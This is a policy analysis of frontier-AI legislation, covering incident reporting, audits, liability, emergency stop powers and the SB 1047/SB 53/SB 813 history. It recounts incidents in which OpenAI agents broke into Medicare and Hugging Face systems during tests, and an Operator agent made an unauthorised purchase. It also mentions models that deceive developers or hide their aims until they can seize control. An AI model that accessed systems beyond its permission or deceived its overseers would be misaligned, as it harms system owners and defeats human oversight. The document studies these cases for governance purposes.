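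However, California's list leaves out most near misses. Only its last item can apply when nobody has been hurt and no catastrophe has occurred. If a model broke into a hospital's network and harmed no one, its developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer. The law also would not require a report about a hiring system that rejected thousands of applicants because of their race. Safety and ethics researchers can therefore agree on "incident reporting" and still disagree about the most important line in the law, the definition of an incident.

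There were good reasons to start with a narrow definition. Bommasani and colleagues warn that in other fields, overly broad criteria made the useful reports hard to find. They wanted officials to review the criteria regularly and perhaps have the power to widen them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review every year which models and developers the law should cover, but the definitions it must review do not include "critical safety incident".

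California also has no equivalent of aviation's accident investigators. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the law's reporting provisions do not give it power to search a company's records or question its staff. The office may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the provisions create no direct way to warn other developers. Those developers may need the warning most, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

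From January 2027 the office must also send the legislature and governor an anonymized annual summary of incidents. So few companies build frontier models that a detailed summary might still identify the developer, but other companies would learn little from a vague one.

### What employees could reveal

A company that conceals an incident also conceals the evidence that it broke the reporting rule. The fines alone may not deter it. SB 53 defines large frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The risk that an employee will tell the authorities may be a stronger deterrent.

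Whistleblower laws often protect people only when they report illegal conduct. Bommasani and colleagues see a gap here, because a company might violate its own safety policy by releasing a model without breaking any law. SB 53 closes part of this gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who reveals that managers skipped a promised test can then point to a legal violation.

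SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about such violations, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. Bommasani and colleagues had asked whether to include contractors, and SB 53's new protection does not cover them.

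### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

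The information took three months to reach the prime minister's office.

| Stage (Australian dates) | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI's security team had documented it, by 12 August | 54 days | Better monitoring by OpenAI or the portal's operators |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September | 29 days | A reporting deadline |
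| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days | A dedicated contact point for urgent AI incidents |

If the reporting period had started on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the email forward by 26 days, and a 15-day deadline by 14. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That concern is reasonable because a hasty report may be wrong, but a company can send a short warning first and correct it later, as SB 53 allows.

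Neither American law would have applied those deadlines to this breach, even if the RAISE Act had been in force. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. According to the published accounts, an agent got around the portal's defences, but nothing in them suggests that it deceived OpenAI. Even if the breach had qualified, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it to an office in California, which may pass reports to the US government but has no stated duty to tell a foreign one. For the same reasons, SB 53's new protection would probably not have covered an OpenAI employee who alerted the Australian authorities in August.

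A useful duty would therefore have to cover unauthorised access by an AI agent even when nobody is hurt, and require the developer to tell the owner of the accessed system. Australia may adopt a similar duty. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes an official review recommending that the government consider compulsory reporting, with a deadline, of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted the recommendation in November and described the reporting as mandatory, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no duty and set no start date. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou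 inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

Legislators would still have to decide how much misbehaviour is worth reporting. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs. If one run in a million contained something reportable, that review alone would have produced thousands of reports.

The government was mostly responsible for the nine days after the email, although OpenAI made matters worse by writing to an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours and then spent several days checking the vulnerability. A law that specifies whom to contact would help, as long as someone is on duty to answer.

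A reporting duty could not have directly removed the first 54 days of delay, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered it only because it had begun looking for similar cases after the July attack on Hugging Face. The portal's operators had missed it too. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery may discourage companies from searching old records, since whatever they find could bring a fine or a scandal. Australia may offset this by giving companies some protection from penalties if they report promptly, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But that protection would not help much if companies never looked for breaches, so a reporting law would also need to require monitoring.

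### Warnings before a catastrophe

Reporting an incident may prevent a worse one. The Medicare breach happened the month before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the breach immediately, it would have had a warning that its agents might break into outside systems to complete a task. It is impossible to know whether the company would have changed its tests in time.

How much protection such warnings offer depends on how many smaller failures come before a catastrophe, and how many of them anyone reports. Suppose a fault causes *n* smaller failures for every catastrophe, on average, and a fraction *r* of them leads to a report. If the failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability that the catastrophe comes before the first report is

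1 / (1 + *nr*).

If there are 100 smaller failures per catastrophe and all of them are reported, the chance that a catastrophe happens before the first report is about 1%. If developers detect only a tenth of the failures, the chance rises to 9%. If the law also covers only the 5% of failures that injure someone, it rises to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show why detection and the definition of an incident can matter more than whether the reporting deadline is three days or fifteen.

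Companies may also fail to report incidents they detect. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with compulsory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines. They think reporting systems work best when the people reporting share the regulator's interest in solving the problem. AI developers probably share that interest when criminals are attacking all their models, but less so when a report would delay a product or help a lawsuit against them.

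Some dangers may produce no smaller failures to report. A terrorist who uses a model to make a virus may succeed at the first serious attempt, and the developer may learn of it only after people fall ill. Reporting also shares a weakness with punitive damages, because *n* would be zero for a system that hid its aims until it could seize control.

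## What happened when the agreed measures reached legislators and companies?

Legislators have mostly adopted the measures that make AI companies disclose information. They have been slower to let anyone stop a model, and have done least to make developers pay for harm. The European Union has gone furthest. California's governor vetoed a broad bill in 2024, but a narrower one became law a year later. As of early December 2026, the US Congress had several competing proposals but had passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

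### California's first attempt

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, combined safety plans, audits, penalties for harm, a compute threshold and customer checks. It therefore tested whether people who supported these measures separately would accept them in a single law. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to

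- protect a model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, all before training it;
- hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough compute to train such a model. If a developer's violation hurt someone or damaged property, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing a licence, and a court might have reviewed that judgement later.

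Researchers split over the bill. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had asked for many of the same measures in their joint statement that year, wrote to the governor in support, with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. They thought the bill was light compared with the risks. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that it would punish developers for what others did with their models, discourage companies from releasing models openly, and do nothing about bias or deepfakes. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two other prominent machine-learning scientists, also opposed it. Ng wanted the law to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

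Li's first objection was the hardest to fix. Legislators had partly addressed it by making anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. But removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have had to guard against it, and a developer that releases a model openly has few ways to do so. Excusing such developers, though, would leave nobody with much money responsible for a model whose safeguards had been removed.

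Legislators weakened the bill in August 2024. They dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings. Compute thresholds do have this weakness, but it cannot have been decisive, because SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The two bills differed mainly in what they required developers to do.

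| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety plan** | Developers write one and follow it | Large developers publish one and follow it |
| **Release** | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | The developer decides, but must publish a report on the model |
| **Outside audit** | Every year | Not required, though large developers must say how far outside evaluators took part |
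| **Ability to shut the model down** | Required | Not required |
| **Customer checks for computing clusters** | Required | Not required |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the penalty for a first violation of SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. Both bills included incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

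Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Li was one of its three leaders. The group's report, by Bommasani and colleagues, favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment of risks. Li, a leading opponent of SB 1047, could therefore accept most of the measures that only produce information. The group also supported audits, but SB 53 did not include them.

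*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) shows how little a disclosure law can require. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law, SB 53, by publishing a brief safety framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. Illinois went further in 2026 and required audits, which the experts RAND questioned early in 2025 had considered one of the least promising measures. But developers there will choose and pay their auditors, and the law doesn't explicitly empower any agency to write detailed rules for them. Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI safety, expects auditors to compete by being undemanding.

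### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Almost every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Unlike any of the American laws on frontier models, the Act therefore combines measures that safety researchers want with at least one that the pause letter's critics asked for.

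A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter asks them to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, to use outside evaluators in most cases, and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

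On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will use them.

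Europe also delayed part of its law. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies had complained about the burden and missing technical standards. The delay means that the rules that matter most to researchers who study discrimination will take effect more than a year after the Commission began enforcing those on systemic risk.

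### Four federal proposals

Some members of Congress first tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined a three-year limit on state AI laws with federal safety duties.

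*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was 269 pages long and might have gone to eight House committees, so its authors split it into smaller bills. They introduced the rules for frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over an AI safety bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Meanwhile, Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft.

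The table's details on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) come from the U.S. House of Representatives' bill text. Its details on the Senate draft come from Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), and those on Anthropic's draft come from Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The details of these two drafts are less certain because they are secondhand.

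| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Large developers assess their models; licensed auditors review them every six months | The same, but only the very largest developers need a licensed auditor; other large ones need a yearly compliance audit | Negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests | Developers test for serious risks; registered evaluators review them regularly |
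| **Power to block a model** | No dedicated power, though attorneys general can seek injunctions | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | The government; developers could go to court | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| **Liability** | Fines of up to $1 million a day per violation; general state law still applies | The same; licensed auditors are largely immune from lawsuits | A duty of care; victims' right to sue unclear | No new right to sue reported |
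| **Compute** | Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | Covers the most advanced models; no threshold reported | Covers developers of very large models |
| **State law** | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Permanently overrides rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
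| **Position after the November elections** | Replaced by smaller bills | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it | Stalled before the elections, with no text published by mid-September | Private draft, not a bill |

Unlike Representative Jayapal's charter plan, none of the four would require a licence for a model. They also do not appear to include the customer checks that SB 1047 would have required from operators of computing clusters. All the proposals with a known compute provision use compute only to determine which developers the law covers.

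The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, the Commerce Department would have no power to cover smaller models that match today's regulated ones.

The bill also sets an unusual safety standard, under which a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 0.4% chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $400 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass. Most people would probably not accept a 1-in-250 chance of a disaster on that scale, and many of the people exposed to it might receive none of the benefits.

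### Who could stop a model

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls, which were not designed for stopping AI models, to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model because of concerns about cyberattacks. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public completely. He describes this as an improvised licensing regime that gave the company no due process, whether or not the danger justified it.

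Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". "Imminent" means present or impending, and the bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The procedure would have several steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer must get a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
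2. The developer may ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only after finding that the risk still exists.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

Anyone who broke an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison. The bill would also make such orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would therefore give the government a clear power but prevent a repeat of the Fable order on those grounds.

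Anthropic's draft sets the same thresholds for harm but would make the Commerce Department persuade a judge before a model had to stop, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. This would better protect companies from a government that wanted to punish them, which the Cato Institute fears, but it would also be slower. Under the FRONTIER Act the secretary could act first, and until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A model that was copying itself to outside computers might spread further before a hearing, but six weeks off the market could badly damage a developer that had done nothing wrong.

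Both versions would be weak against dangers that are serious but not imminent. If an auditor found that a model sometimes deceived its developer, but no attack was expected, the FRONTIER Act would require the auditor to recommend changes and the developer to reply within two weeks. The bill sets fines for refusing access or failing to reply, but a developer could reject the advice without being fined unless it also broke its own safety framework. The secretary could not issue an order until the risk became imminent.

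The senators discussed a more general duty of care, which would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). This duty would be closer to the one in SB 1047 than any other part of the federal proposals.

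### The fight over state laws

All four proposals would override some state laws. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported the June draft, said that a patchwork of fifty state laws would make the United States fall behind China (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that unions and consumer groups opposed the draft because of the clause overriding state laws, and that the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as a basis for dialogue.

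Trahan's office said the June draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, as well as the laws on catastrophic risk, Saxena reports. Disclosure of training data is one of the measures that AI ethics researchers have demanded most consistently. They would have lost this requirement in exchange for audits that cover only catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but it omits the three-year limit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that these laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for federal auditors would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support this objection. Large developers would have up to a year to publish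 a safety framework, and the largest would not need a licensed auditor until a year after the government had licensed one able to take the work.

The bill has lost support over the dispute, even among people who like its safety rules. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode too many state laws. He expected most of the AI safety community to support, or at least tolerate, a deal in which federal rules replaced only the equivalent state rules.

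In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and Trump could veto a new one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore describes the timing and scope of any law as uncertain. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will serve in the new House.

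### Promises that no one can enforce

While Congress debated, companies changed their own rules. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. In February 2026 it removed that pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy has some logic, because a less careful company may take the lead if only the most careful one pauses. But the pledge would have mattered most in a close race, when every developer has the strongest reason to cut corners.

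SB 53 could not have prevented the change. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but lets them rewrite a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047, which would have made yearly audits compulsory. They have now agreed to an audit, but they can negotiate its terms and will not be fined if they ignore its findings.

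### Why some measures passed and others did not

Requirements for published safety plans and incident reports passed most easily, and California, New York, Illinois and the EU all have them in some form. Whistleblower protection has also done fairly well, although the June draft protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, and the FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers. Audit requirements failed in California and later passed in Illinois. Customer checks disappeared from safety bills, and liability made the least progress. Some members of Congress want to let victims of hacking by AI agents sue, but Crowell & Moring lists those proposals as separate bills.

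**Cost to industry** explains much of the difference between the two California bills. Publishing a safety plan is cheap, while audits, customer checks and penalties linked to training costs are more expensive. Cost explains less of the federal debate. The trade group NetChoice complained that audits would endanger trade secrets, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But Anthropic included regular outside evaluations in its own draft, and Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support audits. The FRONTIER Act's strictest audit duties would apply to only about five companies, *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates, and all of them could afford an auditor. Liability is different because a company can't budget for an unlimited claim the way it can for an audit.

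Competition with China has influenced the form of the proposals more than their strictness. Houchin cited it to argue for a single national rule, which could be strict or weak. It has also helped the chip bills, which were the compute measures closest to passing in early December. Legislators who want to keep chips from China can support controls that safety researchers also value, but SB 1047's checks on domestic customers did not serve that goal.

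The dispute over federal and state power best explains the delay in Congress. Obernolte and Trahan had agreed on audits, incident reports and an emergency power to stop models, but then lost support over who else could make rules. The dispute doesn't explain why SB 1047 failed in California, since that bill had no clause about who else could make rules.

**Disagreement among researchers** mattered in California, where Newsom could veto the bill without rejecting scientific advice because eminent scientists had advised him both ways. They disagreed most about the parts that SB 53 later left out, especially a developer's responsibility for harm that others do with its model. Researchers have been less divided over the measures considered in Congress. The Fable order and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 also made it easier for politicians to support the power to stop a model than it had been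 two years earlier.

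## Do the measures strengthen or weaken one another?

Most of the measures work better together, because each produces information that another needs. Measures conflict when complying with one measure protects a developer from another, or when a company's honest report becomes evidence against it in court. California's legislature considered protecting certified AI developers from lawsuits, but dropped the idea before its audit bill, SB 813, became law in September 2026.

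### What each measure supplies to the others

Testing and audit standards help courts in negligence cases decide what a careful developer would have done. Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' association, argued that courts can already use good private standards to define reasonable care (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). If most frontier developers test their models for a dangerous ability before release, a developer that skips the test looks careless. A licensing authority needs the same test results to decide whether to approve a model.

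Officials can use compute records to identify which developers to examine, and insurers can use incident reports to set premiums. An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer until it passes an audit. Investors may apply similar pressure. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) advises investors to check whether a company has been audited and has fixed the faults the audit found.

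Liability can make auditors more careful too. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups have argued that auditors should face legal consequences for negligence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act would weaken this incentive by making licensed auditors largely immune from lawsuits. The government could still discipline an auditor for a bad audit, but only after detecting it.

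Relying on the same information also spreads mistakes. Suppose a licensing authority, an insurer and an auditor each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, fewer than 1% of dangerous models get past all three. If they all rely on the same evaluation, they miss the same models, and 20% get past all three.

### The economic case for using both liability and regulation

Shavell's model of the joint use of liability and regulation assumes that each has a weakness. A regulator does not know exactly how dangerous each company's activity is, so it sets one rule for all of them. Companies know more about their own risks, but some do not expect to pay for all the harm they might cause.

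Adding a second developer to the earlier example of a $1 billion accident shows how the two measures can work together. The developers' models are equally likely to cause an accident, but an accident caused by the second model would cost $4 billion. The table shows the cost of safety measures plus the expected harm.

| Safety budget | Chance of an accident | Total for the first model | Total for the second model |
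|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $50 million | $200 million |
| $10 million | 2% | $30 million | $90 million |
| $30 million | 1% | $40 million | $70 million |

Spending and expected damages total least, at $100 million, when the first developer spends $10 million and the second spends $30 million. A regulator that cannot tell the models apart would do best to require $30 million from both, which raises the total to $110 million. If the developers are also strictly liable and can afford the damages, the regulator needs to require only $10 million from each. The second developer will choose to spend another $20 million because that cuts its expected damages by $40 million.

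The rule is still necessary for companies with few assets. A developer that could pay only $100 million after a $1 billion accident would save just $3 million in expected damages by spending $10 million on safety, so liability alone would not lead it to spend the money. Shavell's model similarly implies that regulation should set a minimum standard, lower than it would be without liability, and that liability should lead the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

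This works only if a developer that has met the minimum can still lose in court. If compliance were a complete defence, the second developer would stop at $10 million, and the total cost of its model would rise from $70 million to $90 million.

Weil's case for making liability the core of AI governance applies best to companies like the second developer. An official can require only precautions that somebody has already identified, whereas a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for new precautions. But Weil's plan also depends on other measures, because legislators would have to require the insurance he wants and evaluators would have to measure the danger to determine how much insurance a developer needs. If the possible damage is $10 trillion, every developer is like the one with few assets because none could pay for it, so preventing the damage would depend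 mainly on regulation.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for oversight

Some people would deliberately give up part of this combination. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary exchange:

1. The government authorises and oversees several private bodies, which compete with one another on cost and methods.
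2. A developer chooses one of them, which checks whether the company meets a heightened standard of care.
3. The law protects a certified developer from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

Ball argues that negligence law is poorly suited to cases where customers misuse AI. Courts ask whether a harm was foreseeable, but an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task can foreseeably be misused in an almost unlimited number of ways. He points out that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and that juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Only about half the money paid in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American programme that compensates people injured by vaccines.

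The comparison with telephones is weak in one respect, because an AI model writes its own answers and its developer can train it to refuse some requests, whereas a phone company carries whatever a caller says. Ball also acknowledges that many industries with this protection are heavily regulated, while AI developers could choose whether to accept oversight under his system.

How much the public would lose in this exchange depends on the size of the harm. If someone caused a pandemic with a chatbot's help, most victims would collect little even without the legal protection, because the developer could not pay them all. Giving up their claims in return for better oversight might therefore be reasonable. After a fraud or a shooting, the developer could afford the damages, so the protection would deprive victims of compensation they might otherwise have received. A safety researcher who worries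 mainly about pandemics might therefore accept the exchange, while a victims' lawyer might reject it.

Ethics researchers might reject it for another reason. Ball would let the private bodies cover algorithmic bias, but only if certified developers also received protection from civil rights claims. If a certified developer's system unfairly rejected a job applicant, the applicant might then be unable to sue the developer.

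*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares protection from lawsuits with ordinary liability and with no-fault funds, which pay victims without deciding who was at fault. Protection could encourage companies to be open with auditors, because what they reveal could not be used against them in a tort case. A no-fault fund would suit mistakes that happen despite reasonable precautions. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's Operator agent bought groceries for a reporter for $31.43 without permission, despite OpenAI's safeguard against such purchases.

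Haykel recommends studying how to combine the approaches. A fund could compensate people who lost the right to sue, but it would do little to make developers more careful if they all contributed the same amount. Charging more to developers with worse safety records would restore some of their incentive to be careful.

### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

California considered a version of this exchange in a 2025 bill, SB 813. Its sponsor, Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Legislators changed the bill's effect on lawsuits several times.

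| Version | Effect of certification or an audit on a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certified model gives defendants a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took due care, unless the claimant produces evidence to the contrary |
| January 2026 | No special protection |
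| Signed in September 2026 | An audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the first version as "near total immunity". In one of its examples, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software but sends the vehicles out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer for negligence. The exception for intentional misconduct would also have given companies a reason not to look for dangers, because a company that never looked would be hard to accuse of causing harm on purpose.

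The weaker version stalled in committee in May 2025, according to BillTrack50 (2025). Legislators deleted the presumption of care when they rewrote the bill the following January, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not restore that protection. It lets a developer cite its audit in court, but the court can still find the developer careless. Mondaq calls the clause's exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

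An audit could also hurt a developer's case, for example if the developer had ignored a fault that the auditor told it to fix. A companion law, AB 1405, requires audit reports to include remedies for any deficiencies and requires auditors to keep the reports for at least ten years. Claimants could use those reports as evidence.

Removing the protection avoided the problem in the worked example, where the second developer stops at the legal minimum. But it also removed the main incentive to take part, and SB 813 does not require audits. Developers may still want one to reassure customers or insurers. Governor Newsom asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing state-recognised auditors inside frontier AI companies, which would be a stronger measure if the state required it.

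Federal legislation could still displace California's audit rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the rules because it feared a patchwork of standards, while OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, California might lose some of its audit rules but keep the power to bring lawsuits like the one it filed over the Hugging Face breach.

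### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cyber abilities. California alleges that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face traced their activity from 9 to 13 July, including about two and a half days inside its systems, and reported that they accessed no customer content except five datasets. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible and published a fuller account on 26 August.

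The breach led to political and legal action. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September the legislators who had written the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois asked companies to negotiate an independently verified safety pact. In October California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, and on 16 November he sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

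Different explanations of the breach all support testing dangerous models in a more secure environment. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling the models "rogue", because they were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Bonta also dismissed "science fiction fantasies" and blamed OpenAI's culture, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. A safety researcher might instead see an early loss of control.

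The table shows how each measure might have applied. These are inferences from how the measures work, not the findings of an investigation.

| Measure | Before the breach | During the breach | Afterwards | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Third-party audit** | Check the security of the test environment | Nothing, unless auditors were monitoring the test | Examine what failed | Possibly a lot, but only if the audit covered the test environment |
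| **Release licence** | Nothing for an unreleased model | Nothing | Delay the model's release | Nothing about the breach itself |
| **Development licence** | Require secure testing | Let a regulator stop the test, if it knew | Suspend the licence or add conditions | Possibly a lot, if officials inspected carefully |
| **Liability** | Give OpenAI a financial reason to prevent a breach | Nothing | Make OpenAI pay or change its practices | Probably little beforehand, because the expected damages were small |
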